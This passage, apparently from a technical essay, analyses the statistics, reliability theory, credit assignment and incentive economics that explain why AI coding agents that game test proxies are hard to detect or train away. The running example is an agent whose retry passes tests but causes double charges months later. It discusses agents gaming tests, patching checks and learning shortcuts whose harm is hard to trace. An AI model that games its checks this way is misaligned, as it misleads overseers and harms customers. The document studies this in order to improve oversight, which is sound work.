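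By the same formula, a smaller online shop with a million customers, half in each group, can reliably detect a change in revenue of about 5.7% or more. If an agent increased completed sales with a misleading offer that reduced later revenue by 3%, the shop would probably not detect the loss.

Retention varies less than spending, but Chou, who works at Netflix, reports that the vast majority of changes to digital products affect it so little that only very large experiments can detect the effect. If 5% of a service's subscribers cancel in a given month, detecting a rise to 5.1% takes 752,000 people per group, the same number needed to detect an agent that games 1% of its tasks.

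### Why a weak link does not prove gaming

Instead of comparing two agents, a company might check whether the tasks that scored best on the proxy also turned out best. If it finds only a weak correlation, it may conclude that the agents are gaming the proxy. But noise in the outcome weakens the correlation too, even when everyone is honest. Statisticians call this attenuation. If a share R of the variance in outcomes reflects the quality of the work, and the rest is noise unrelated to the proxy, then

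observed correlation = true correlation × √R

Suppose R is 4%. Its square root is 0.2, so an excellent proxy with a true correlation of 0.9 has an observed correlation of 0.18. A much worse proxy, perhaps a gamed one, with a true correlation of 0.5 has an observed correlation of 0.10. Someone who saw only one of these observed correlations would probably call the proxy useless in either case.

To tell them apart, statisticians convert each correlation r to

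z = ½ × ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

because the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the correlation. The sample-size formula then becomes

n = 15.68/(z₁ − z₂)² + 3

For correlations of 0.18 and 0.10, this gives about 2,360 pairs of proxy scores and outcomes per group. Without noise, the company would compare 0.9 with 0.5 and need about 22 pairs per group. Even showing that a correlation of 0.10 isn't zero takes about 800 pairs, according to MRC CBU's *A quick guide to choice of sample sizes for Cohen's effect sizes*. A company with a few hundred tasks could easily find no link between its tests and its incidents, even if the tests are reasonably good.

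If the company knows R, it can divide the observed correlation by 0.2 to recover the true one, but this also multiplies the sampling error by five. With 400 tasks, an observed correlation of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.05. The corrected estimate is 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from about 0.4 to past 1, the highest value a correlation can have. So the company still can't rule out the worse proxy.

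The correlation can also be low because the proxy hardly varies, as when nearly every accepted change passes every test. A strong correlation doesn't rule out gaming, because an agent that games 1% of its tasks barely changes the overall correlation.

### Failures too rare to count

Some failures, such as the loss of a customer database, are so damaging that a company would care about a risk of one in 10,000 tasks. Its records will usually contain no such failure. If each task independently has a probability p of failing this badly, the chance of no such failure in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n tasks without such a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three").

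After 1,000 tasks without a severe failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which at 100 tasks a week would mean about 16 severe failures a year. Lowering that upper limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 tasks without a severe failure, or almost six years of work at that pace. These limits assume that every severe failure was visible. If only a fifth appear within the observation window, the limit after 1,000 tasks rises to 1.5%.

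Engineers met the same problem long ago in aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no other knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. Assuming a constant failure rate, they calculated the chance that it will run for a further time t:

chance of no failure = t₀/(t₀ + t)

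When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. In late October, the payment service had run for nearly eight months without charging anyone twice. By this formula, it had about an 89% chance of running another month without a double charge and a 50% chance of running another eight. Even these odds were too optimistic, because the November sale created conditions that had not occurred in the earlier months.

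Other evidence can support a stronger claim than testing alone, but only if that evidence is already very strong before the test. In one example, someone who wants to claim a typical time to failure of a million hours after testing for only a thousand has to believe the claim almost fully before the test begins. A good track record adds less than people may think. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the expected chance of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, that is only about 92%.

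Fixing faults as they appear raises reliability, but more and more slowly. In test data Littlewood and Strigini present from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing had removed the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

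Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and one failure is far too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

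Engineers can't avoid the problem by combining several less reliable programs either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would hardly ever fail together. But if two actually fail together once in ten million hours, the system is hundreds of times less reliable than independence would imply, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, each run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Likewise, when a company has a second agent review the first agent's work, multiplying their error rates may understate how often errors get through, because both agents may miss the same difficult cases.

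Faster testing helps with some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives only one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of more than a million years. Littlewood and Strigini, who returned to the subject in 2011 in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers have attributed to them, since what people can establish depends on the system and the evidence. But they argue that as tests grow longer, the main doubt becomes whether the program that checks the answers is right. The payment test checked only the order's status, so it could have run a billion times without finding a double charge.

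### Checking every week

Few companies will wait three years before looking at the results. Suppose a company compares its two agents every week, using all the data so far, and raises an alarm the first time the difference is significant at the 5% level. Even if both agents are equally good, the chance of at least one alarm in either direction is about 14% after five checks and about 32% after 50. If the company keeps checking indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

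The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each check so that the total risk stays at 5%. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule with five planned checks, the difference must exceed 4.56 standard errors at the first check, but only 2.04 at the last. In the main example, the company would need at most about 8,400 tasks per group, only 3% more than with a single test at the end. But after the first fifth of the tasks, it could stop only if the measured difference were at least 3.6 percentage points. The rule can therefore detect large differences early, but it won't reveal a one-point difference much sooner than a single test would.

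Tasks from last month have had little time to fail. If gamed work fails later than honest work, early comparisons will be biased in favour of the gaming agent, and a reassuring result at the first check may reverse by the third.

False alarms also add up across agents. Suppose a company tests 100 agents once each, and only two of them game their proxies. A two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power will catch 1.6 of those two on average. It will also wrongly mark 2.5% of the 98 honest agents as worse, or about 2.5 agents, so about three in five of the agents it flags will be honest. An alarm at the 5% level is therefore a good reason to inspect an agent's work directly, but not to retire the agent.

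### When outcomes expose harm quickly

Large harms can be detected from few outcomes. If every task is gamed and gamed work fails 25% of the time instead of 5%, about 50 tasks per group, or one week's work, are enough to detect the difference. When the November sale led to thousands of double charges, the problem was obvious without a significance test, but no amount of data from the quiet months would have revealed it sooner.

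Very large deployments can also reveal small harms. A software supplier whose agents complete a million tasks a week would gather the 16,300 tasks of the main example in under three hours. The 1.5 million tasks needed to expose an agent that games 1% of its work would take only about ten days. The supplier would still have to wait for the failures to appear, and it would need its customers to report their outcomes.

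Littlewood and Strigini accept that experience with many copies of a product can demonstrate very high reliability. They cite telephone switches in the American Bell system, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Even a very long record of reliability hadn't ruled out a fault that affected many switches at once.

A company with fewer tasks can sometimes still detect gaming by counting a more specific outcome. Failures of all kinds occur on 5% of honest tasks, and most have nothing to do with gaming. Suppose that repeated charges occur on only 0.1% of honest tasks, and that gaming raises this to 1.1%. The difference is still one percentage point, but it is easier to detect because there are fewer unrelated failures, so the company needs about 940 tasks per group instead of 8,150. However, the company has to know what kind of harm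 to look for, and it would miss an agent that games in some other way.

### Where an honest comparison group would come from

Every calculation so far assumes that one group is honest. If the company already knew the exact failure rate of honest work, it would not need that group. Lehr notes that comparing one group with a known value halves the number of tasks needed in that group, so the main example would take about 4,100 tasks in total instead of 16,300. But a rate taken from last year's work, or from another firm's, could easily be wrong by one percentage point, which is the whole difference the company is trying to detect.

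The comparison agent may game the same tests, especially if its developers trained it similarly. If both agents game 10% of their tasks, their failure rates are equal and no sample size will reveal the gaming. If the comparison agent games 5%, the failure rates are 6% and 5.5%, and the number of tasks needed rises to about 34,000 per group, which would take 13 years at 100 tasks a week across both groups.

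Human engineers are an imperfect alternative because they can also patch a test to make it pass, and many now use AI tools themselves, which is why Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group. Records of who wrote what can also be wrong. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 contributions that their data credited to agents and judged 67% to be the agent's own work, 22% a mixture and 6% human work. Leaving out the human contributions they found made no difference to their main estimate, but heavier mixing would make the agent and human groups look more alike.

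The company could try to create an honest group by having engineers thoroughly check a random half of the agent's tasks before release, but the engineers would remove ordinary mistakes as well as gamed fixes. If the failure rate dropped from 6% to 4%, the company would know how much the checking helped, but not how much of the drop came from removing gamed fixes. It could instead tell the engineers to replace only the gamed fixes, but few companies would knowingly release software with other faults to get a cleaner comparison.

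Having two agents attempt the same task avoids differences in difficulty, and agents can do this more cheaply than people can. But usually only one version goes into service, so only one has an outcome. Even with an honest comparison group, a higher failure rate shows only that the other agent's work is worse. An agent that never games its tests but handles unusual cases badly could produce the same 6%.

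## How delay and noise weaken credit assignment

A company can replace a bad agent knowing only that its work turns out worse, but to retrain the agent, it has to use the outcomes to change the specific decisions that caused the harm. Two kinds of delay make this difficult. *Delay within a task* occurs because an agent makes hundreds or thousands of decisions before it gets a score. *Delay after a task* is the time between the end of the work and its effects, such as the eight months between the retry and the double charges.

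Research on "delayed rewards" mostly deals with delay within a task, where the score arrives as soon as an attempt ends and developers can rerun the task as often as they can afford. Refunds in November arrive some time after the agent finishes its work, and developers can't freely rerun the task that led to them.

### One score for every decision

The first section gave the basic training update as (R − b) × ∇ log π(attempt), where R is the attempt's score and b is the average score. An attempt is a series of decisions, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

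update = (R − b) × [∇ log π(decision 1) + ∇ log π(decision 2) + … + ∇ log π(decision T)]

The same number, R − b, multiplies every term. If an attempt scores 3 points above average, then reading a log file, renaming a variable and adding the retry all get a weight of 3.

Training still works on average because a harmful decision turns up slightly more often in bad attempts than in good ones. A decision that makes no difference turns up about equally often in both, so its weights cancel out, but this can take a very long time.

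Suppose a shortcut lowers the final outcome by 1, and each attempt also contains 1,000 other decisions that each add an independent variance of 1. The outcome then has a standard deviation of about 32. If half of N attempts contain the shortcut, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of

SE = √(1000/(N/2) + 1000/(N/2)) = √(4000/N)

The shortcut's effect on the outcome is two standard errors from zero when N is 16,000. If the shortcut also raises a proxy by 1, and the proxy's variance is only 0.25, the same calculation gives N = 4. With 100 week-long tasks finishing each week, the gain in the proxy would be detectable in the first week, but the harm to the outcome would take about three years to detect, not counting any delay after the tasks.

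Two standard errors is a lenient standard. Reaching the 80% power used in the previous section would take about 31,000 attempts. A shortcut that appears in only one attempt in 100 takes about 400,000 attempts to detect from the outcome and about 100 from the proxy.

Delay within a task is usually handled with a *critic*, a second model that estimates the final score from each point in an attempt. A decision then gets credit for how much it improves on the critic's estimate, which removes the effect of earlier luck. *GraphHCA* (2026) points out that training a critic as large as a language model takes a lot of compute and is especially hard when scores are rare.

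### Noise and bias

Random noise makes each update less reliable, but the errors are equally likely to go either way, so updates still point towards better outcomes on average. Noise therefore doesn't favour gaming by itself, and a developer with enough attempts can train on very noisy outcomes.

Noise can still disrupt training when attempts are few. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that assign credit to each step by comparing attempts that passed through the same situation. If the model tried an unusual action only once or twice and happened to succeed, these methods gave the action far too much credit, and training began to oscillate in its later stages. Li, Zhou and colleagues address this by shrinking estimates that rest on few attempts.

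Delay is more dangerous than noise when it affects which outcomes the developer counts. With a 30-day observation window, a retry that causes a failure after day 30 counts as a success, and collecting more attempts doesn't correct the error.

Bad results may take longer to arrive than good ones, or the reverse, which biases the average of the results so far. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of clinical trials, in which some side effects appear later than others. The bias can go in opposite directions for different options, so the best option can look worse than a poor one while many results are missing.

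Discounting has a similar effect. Many training methods multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 per day, a loss of 10 that arrives after 240 days counts as only 0.9, so an immediate proxy gain of 1 outweighs it. Companies also discount future money, but no ordinary interest rate would shrink a loss by 91% in eight months.

Faulty attribution also causes bias. An engineer who changed the payment service in October may get the blame for a retry from March. Some common training methods have the same built-in bias toward recent actions. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* that the standard way of passing credit backwards relies on how close in time an action and an outcome are, so a distant cause gets exponentially less credit than a recent one.

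### When gaming pays

A simple rule shows how these biases combine. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that the gain and the loss are on the same scale. On average, training favours gaming when

proxy gain > later loss × share that surfaces in time × share correctly attributed

Suppose gaming raises the proxy by 1 and later causes a loss of 10. If a fifth of the loss appears in time and the developer traces 30% of that to the right decision, the penalty is 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6. This is less than the gain of 1, so gaming is still rewarded overall. If half of the loss appears in time and the developer still traces 30% of it, the penalty rises to 1.5 and outweighs the gain.

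The rule leaves out noise because noise doesn't change the average. The other 70% of the loss that surfaces counts against other decisions, which may include honest repairs.

A developer who knew both shares could correct for them by multiplying every traced loss by 1/(0.2 × 0.3), or about 17. This would restore the full penalty of 10 but would also multiply the noise by 17. However, nobody knows what share of the harm from gamed work stays hidden, and the correction fails if none of that harm surfaces in time, because there is no loss to multiply.

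The agent's behaviour can also change the shares. In the case with a penalty of 1.5, suppose the agent learns to spread a shortcut over several files, which halves the share that the developer traces correctly. The penalty falls to 0.75, and the agent again gains more from gaming than it loses. Training on outcomes would then favour shortcuts whose harm is hard to trace.

### Outcomes for a model that has gone

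When a late outcome arrives, the developer may already have replaced the model that did the work. Cursor, for example, can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours. At that rate, it would release more than 1,100 versions between March and November.

Such feedback is *stale*. The update formula is correct only for the model that made the attempt, because its average depends on how often that model makes each decision. Statisticians can adapt an old attempt to a new model by weighting it:

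weight = probability of the attempt under the new model ÷ probability under the old model

This weight, like the probability of an attempt, is a product over all the attempt's decisions. If the new model is 1% more likely than the old one to make each of 1,000 decisions, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If it is 1% less likely each time, the weight is about 1/23,000. With weights this far apart, a few old attempts would dominate the update.

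Old outcomes are still useful as evidence about a habit. If engineers learn in November that retries around payments cause double charges, they can write a test for such retries, and the lesson applies to every later model that might add one. But a person has to work out the lesson, and it covers only the kind of harm that has already occurred.

### What a learner can do while it waits

Mathematicians use *bandit* problems to study delay after a task. In these problems, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the option it chose. They measure its performance by *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

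Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay can be surprisingly cheap. Their method for a stable world keeps a queue of results for each option. An ordinary learner, designed for immediate results, runs inside it. When that learner picks an option with a stored result, it gets the result at once. Otherwise the method keeps choosing the option in the real world until a result arrives. The regret is then at most

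regret without delay + Σ (gap of each option × largest number of results outstanding for it)

Suppose a company compares two agents with a gap of one percentage point between their failure rates. It assigns 100 tasks a week and waits 35 weeks for each result, so up to 3,500 results are outstanding at any time. The delay therefore adds at most 0.01 × 3,500 = 35 failures, however long the comparison runs.

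The penalty for delay is much larger if the options' results can change in any way from one task to the next. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running a separate learner for each outstanding result, with each learner waiting for its own feedback. Limits on regret typically grow with the square root of the number of tasks, so 3,500 outstanding results would make the limit about 59 times as large. Agent work probably lies between the two cases, since models, code and customers change, but not at random. A better method might also reduce the penalty, since Joulani and colleagues ruled this out only for some simpler problems.

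Both results assume that each piece of feedback is labelled with the decision it concerns. The finding that delay does little harm in a stable world also assumes that the length of the delay doesn't depend on how good the outcome is. Latent defects break both assumptions, because a refund isn't labelled with the March change and only failures ever produce a signal.

Online advertising has the opposite problem to software, where work counts as a success until a failure appears. A customer may buy something weeks after seeing an advert, so Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, count an advert as a failure until the purchase arrives. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) observes that a purchase missing today may only be late.

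Lancewicki and colleagues calculated how much more delay hurts learning when it depends on the result. If it doesn't, the learner can wait for the faster half of the results and ignore the rest, so a few results that take decades do no harm. Its regret is then roughly twice the ordinary regret plus the median delay. If delay does depend on the result, the missing half may differ from the half that arrived, so the learner has to wait for nearly all the results. Their guarantee requires a share of 1 − gap/4, or 99.75% of the results for a gap of one percentage point. At the pace of the mixed fast and slow defects in the section on hidden defects, this would take about 14.5 years. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

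In the preprint *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, Han (November 2026) considers results that may never arrive and that, when they do, identify the option chosen but not the specific decision. Han's method treats every missing result as a complete success and lowers its estimate as worse results come in. Most companies already interpret a lack of reports from a running program the same way. Han proves that the method works even if no success is ever reported, as long as the failures of the worse options arrive in time.

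Han also found that learning becomes impossible once the share of results that stay hidden is as large as the gap between two agents' failure rates. Suppose the rates differ by one percentage point and 1% of each agent's results stay hidden. If the hidden results are all failures for one agent and all successes for the other, they account for the whole difference. The visible records are identical whichever agent has the hidden failures, so no learner can tell which agent is better, and regret grows for as long as the work continues. When the hidden share is smaller than the gap, learning is possible but slow. At 90% of the gap, the part of the regret that comes from statistical uncertainty can be 100 times as large as with no hidden results, and in the worst case no method avoids this.

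These are worst cases, and real hidden failures may not follow such an unfavorable pattern. But gamed work is more likely than honest work to have hidden failures, so the assumption that makes the problem impossible is more plausible here than in most applications.

### Dividing one score among many decisions

Theoretical results are more encouraging about delay within a task. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compares learners that see a reward after every step with learners that see only the total at the end. The number of attempts they need differs by at most a factor that grows with the number of steps, as long as one fixed mixture of experience covers the situations that any strategy might reach. That factor is small for a game with ten moves but could be large for a week of agent work with thousands of decisions.

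Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d unknown quantities. A learner that sees a reward after each step needs a number of attempts that grows with d², while a learner that sees only the total reward needs a number that grows exponentially with d. No algorithm that sees only the total can avoid this exponential growth.

Several methods try to recover the missing step rewards. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, trains a model to predict the final score from the steps so far, and gives each step the change in the prediction:

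credit for step t = prediction after step t − prediction before step t

If the predicted outcome of the payment task is 6 before the agent adds the retry and 4 afterwards, the retry immediately gets a credit of −2, and none of that drop is assigned to later steps. The credits add up to the final prediction minus the starting one, so RUDDER redistributes credit without changing the total.

But the prediction falls from 6 to 4 only if the predictor has already learned, from the same noisy outcomes, that retries lead to losses. In the example with 1,000 other decisions, it would need about the same 16,000 attempts as the agent to learn this. It could need fewer if it generalised from other tasks with similar retries.

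Learning the step rewards separately from the agent's strategy is also risky. Chen and colleagues show that a learner that first fits a model of the rewards and then acts on it can get stuck, because it never tries the actions that would correct the model. For example, an agent that always adds a retry would give its reward predictor no real repairs to learn from.

Some outcomes are not the sum of contributions from individual steps, although earlier work usually assumed they were. In *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots on scores that gave extra weight to the best steps or squared the total, with delays of 5 to 500 steps. Their method learns how much each step counts in the context of the whole sequence, and it outperformed methods that assume a plain sum. But it can only distribute credit within the sequence it observes. The double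 charges depended on both the retry and the November sale, and the sale wasn't one of the agent's steps.

### Asking which decisions came before the outcome

*Hindsight credit assignment*, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, works backwards from an outcome. It trains a model to estimate how likely the agent was to have taken an action, given what happened later, and compares that with how likely the action was in the first place. In the version based on rewards, the value of action a in situation s is the average of

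P(a | s, later reward) / P(a | s) × later reward

Suppose an agent adds a retry in 20% of payment tasks. 5% of payment tasks lead to a double charge, which costs 10, and 80% of the tasks with a double charge contain a retry. The ratio of these two retry rates is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The average loss over all payment tasks is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the expected loss after a retry is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Without a retry, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the expected loss is about 0.13. If a decision is equally common before good and bad outcomes, the ratio is 1 whichever way the agent decides, so the decision's credits cancel exactly and it adds no noise.

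Ramesh and colleagues found that COCOA, a version of this method that Meulemans and colleagues published in 2023, fails on a 50-step task in which only the first decision matters. The right first decision brings a reward of 0.02 at the end and the wrong one brings −0.02, while each step in between gives a random reward of −0.08 or 0.12. COCOA uses the hindsight ratio only for future rewards, so it credited each random reward to the action the agent had just taken. It learned very slowly even when the researchers supplied a perfect hindsight model.

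Their own method, R-HCA, applies the ratio to immediate rewards too, and learned much faster. In a simpler test with two actions and very noisy rewards, it reduced the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because this test also used a perfect hindsight model. To build one, a developer would already have to know how each action affects the reward, which is what the agent is being trained to learn. But R-HCA also learned faster than the alternatives on the 50-step task when it had to learn its hindsight model during training.

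Another experiment varied delay and noise separately in a task where a paddle had to catch a falling object. The paddle froze after a set number of steps, which created the delay, and random rewards added the noise. When the paddle froze after four of the 39 steps and the random rewards were large, a standard critic-based method failed almost completely, while R-HCA did well. When the random rewards were small, the critic-based method was the best at nearly every delay.

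R-HCA also performed much worse than the critic in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing whose reward depends on speed, tilt and leg contact. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that when several factors affect a reward, the hindsight model can't identify which action produced it. A company's revenue or monthly refunds depend on far more factors.

Their 50-step task is also easier than a real business in one respect, because each random reward arrives as a separate number. The learner can ignore the 49 irrelevant rewards and concentrate on the last one, whereas monthly revenue combines everything into one total. A company can make both credit assignment and statistical tests easier by counting repeated charges separately from other complaints.

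Stale feedback also limits these methods. A hindsight model describes how a particular agent tends to behave, so it becomes inaccurate as training changes the agent. Ramesh and colleagues say that developers therefore usually train it only on the latest attempts, which would exclude outcomes that arrive months later.

Researchers have recently adapted the idea to language-model agents. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presented a method called HCAPO, which runs the language model again with the outcome in view. *GraphHCA* avoids that extra run. By Bayes' rule, the hindsight ratio for a successful attempt equals

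chance of success after the action ÷ chance of success before it

If 40% of attempts succeed from a given point, and 60% succeed after the agent opens the right file there, the ratio for opening the file is 1.5. The developer needs only one number for each situation, instead of a probability for everything the agent might have written.

### Replaying a decision

Developers can also test a decision directly by going back and making a different one. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) describes a method that does this. When an attempt reaches a situation in which another attempt succeeded, the method starts a second branch with the successful action, lets the agent continue, and assigns credit based on the difference between the two results.

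Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account of the statistics in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*. They save the state of an agent's tools before each decision. Later they restore that state twice, once to run the chosen action and once to run an alternative, and let the same fixed model finish both attempts. The rule for picking the alternative must not depend on the chosen action, because a comparison tailored to each action could make a bad decision look good.

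Replaying every decision costs too much, so a model predicts the credit of each one, and the researchers replay only a random sample:

credit = prediction + (1/q) × (observed difference − prediction) if replayed, otherwise the prediction

Here q is the chance of a replay. Suppose q is 0.1 and the model predicts a credit of 0.2 for a search that makes no difference. Nine times out of ten, there is no replay and the credit stays at 0.2. One time in ten, there is a replay and the credit becomes 0.2 + 10 × (0 − 0.2) = −1.8. The average credit is zero, which is correct.

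The trained agents gave a correct answer with complete evidence 56.7% of the time on one set of questions that require several linked facts, and 36.8% of the time on another. This was about four percentage points better than a method that used the same replays without the correction. Meng and colleagues stress that assigning credit correctly on average does not guarantee that any single update improves the agent.

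The correction resembles multiplying the traced losses by 17 in the break-even example. It works for replays because the researchers choose q and keep it above zero, but no one chooses the probability that a latent defect surfaces within 30 days.

Replay could reduce the 16,000 attempts. If the shortcut comes halfway through the 1,000 other decisions, both branches share the first 500, which halves the number of attempts needed. A single pair of attempts would be enough to show the difference if the later decisions and their random effects also stayed the same in both branches, but the branches soon diverge because a different program produces different error messages and the agent responds to them.

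To replay a decision, a developer must restore the exact conditions in which it was made. This is possible with a collection of documents or a test environment, but a company cannot undo a retry from March and observe how its customers would have behaved in November without it. The developer could simulate the sale instead, but someone would have to anticipate the need to do so.

More accurate credit assignment can even make gaming worse when the score is a proxy. Suppose a developer replays the payment task from just before the retry. In one branch, the agent adds the retry and the tests pass. In the other, it attempts the proper repair, breaks something else and runs out of time. The comparison correctly shows that the retry raised the test score, and the model learns the shortcut from far fewer attempts than it would from a single score for the whole task. All of these methods trace a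 score to the decisions that produced it, which helps with delay within a task but doesn't improve the score itself.

### The economists' trade-off

Economists have studied the choice between a noisy measure and a distorted one. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers employees who divide their effort among several activities, only some of which their employer can measure. Stronger rewards for the measured activities draw effort away from the rest. For example, paying teachers for their pupils' test scores may raise the scores but reduce curiosity or creative thinking. A fixed wage can therefore be best, and an employer can also limit what employees may do. For a coding agent, the equivalents could be a weaker reward for passing tests or a rule against editing them.

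*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) distinguishes two faults that a performance measure can have. If it is noisy, a cautious employee demands extra pay for accepting the risk. It can also be distorted, meaning that the activities that raise it aren't the ones that benefit the firm.

A simple version of his model has two activities, repair and gaming. A unit of either raises the proxy by 1, but repair raises the true outcome by 1 while gaming lowers it by h. An effort of e costs the employee e²/2 in each activity. If the firm pays b for each point of the proxy, the employee puts an effort of b into both, and the total benefit is

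b − hb − b²/2 − b²/2 = (1 − h)b − b²

The best choice of b gives a benefit of (1 − h)²/4, compared with ½ if the firm could order the right amount of repair. If the firm pays for the true outcome instead, there is no gaming, and the maximum benefit is ½ × 1/(1 + N), where N is the variance of the outcome multiplied by the employee's risk aversion.

| Harm from a unit of gaming (h) | Share of the ideal benefit from the proxy | The true outcome is the better measure if |
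|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | N is below 1 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | N is below 7 |
| 1 | 0% | always |

When gaming is useless but harmless, a precise proxy can be the better choice even though half the effort is wasted. As gaming becomes more harmful, it makes sense to reward the outcome instead, even if it is much noisier. In Baker's model, the choice between rewarding tests and rewarding results therefore depends on h, which a company can estimate only from the same outcomes that are hard to measure.

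The model also helps classify a short observation window. A 30-day incident count is a distorted measure of the true outcome rather than just a noisy one, because the retry improves the count by turning a frequent failure into a rare one. An agent can therefore game the count.

Unlike an employee, a model in training doesn't need extra pay for accepting risk, and noise matters to its developer only because averaging it out takes more attempts. This is less of a problem for a developer with millions of recorded outcomes than for one with a few hundred, so large developers have more reason to train on real results. But more attempts don't reduce distortion, and a large developer that counts outcomes too early will train its model more thoroughly on the wrong measure.

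## Early measures that stand in for late outcomes

Waiting for long-term results is rarely practical. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop about this problem. Large platforms each run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. All the participants said that their companies care most about long-term results, which experiments of this length can't measure. The companies therefore measure an early effect and extrapolate from it. Developers of coding agents do much the same when they train on test results.

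### What makes a surrogate valid

The standard condition for relying on an early measure comes from medicine, where researchers may measure the size of a tumour because survival takes years to observe. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received should add no information about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

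According to *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025), an early measure, or surrogate, can stand in for a late outcome only if the treatment affects the outcome solely through the surrogate and no hidden factor influences both. These conditions can fail even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated.

In the payment service, the surrogate could be the share of test runs that fail, which was 2% before the agent's change. Suppose that in the company's past work, each percentage point taken off this rate saved $1,000 in later costs. The retry lowers the rate to 0.04%, so the predicted saving is $1,960. A proper repair lowers it to zero, for a predicted saving of $2,000. But the retry also affects customers by a route that the test doesn't measure, the second charge, which leads to $60,000 in refunds:

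total effect = effect through the surrogate + effect by other routes = $1,960 − $60,000 = −$58,040

A surrogate is valid only if the agent's action affects the late outcome entirely through it. Here, two changes with almost the same test results differ by about $60,000 in later costs, so those costs depend heavily on which change the agent made. Gaming generally breaks Prentice's condition because it raises the surrogate without the improvement that used to come with it.

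The company could instead count repeated charge requests in its logs, since these requests are a direct step in causing the harm. But the retry almost never runs before November, so this count would also look reassuring in April.

### Building a surrogate index

Athey and colleagues combine several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome, which they call a surrogate index. The method needs two datasets. The first is past data with the early measures and the late outcome, but not necessarily the treatment. The second is the new experiment, which has the treatment and the early measures, but the late outcome has not happened yet.

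Suppose a company wants to compare agents A and B. It first fits a formula to last year's changes:

predicted yearly cost = $100 + $40 × repeated charge requests + $15 × complaints

The company counts both early measures in the first month after each change. It then applies the formula to the new changes and compares the average predicted costs for A and B. If A's changes average three repeated requests and 10 complaints, their predicted cost is $370 each. If B's average one repeated request and 12 complaints, their predicted cost is $320 each. The company can therefore estimate after a month, instead of a year, that B's changes cost $50 less each.

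Using several measures can make Prentice's condition more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advert that attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Clicks alone would make the advert look successful, but also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error. Similarly, using several exams makes it harder for a school to look good by teaching to one test.

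The method also requires random assignment, or an adequate statistical adjustment for the lack of it, and comparable datasets, meaning that the early measures must predict the late outcome in the new work the same way they did in the old. Athey and colleagues prove that these conditions can't be tested with the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. If Prentice's condition fails and the outcome can take any value, the data are compatible with a treatment effect of any size, however good the index looks.

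"The Surrogate Index" tested a method of combining early measures into an index that predicts late outcomes. It used data from GAIN, a Californian job programme from the 1980s that randomly assigned welfare recipients and had nine years of results. The test set aside the late results from one site, Riverside, and built the index from three others. Riverside's programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The gain in the first six quarters was 11.7 points, so extrapolating it would have given nearly twice the true effect. The index used employment, earnings and welfare receipt from the same six quarters and predicted a gain of 6.1 points. With only one quarter of data, it predicted 1.1 points.

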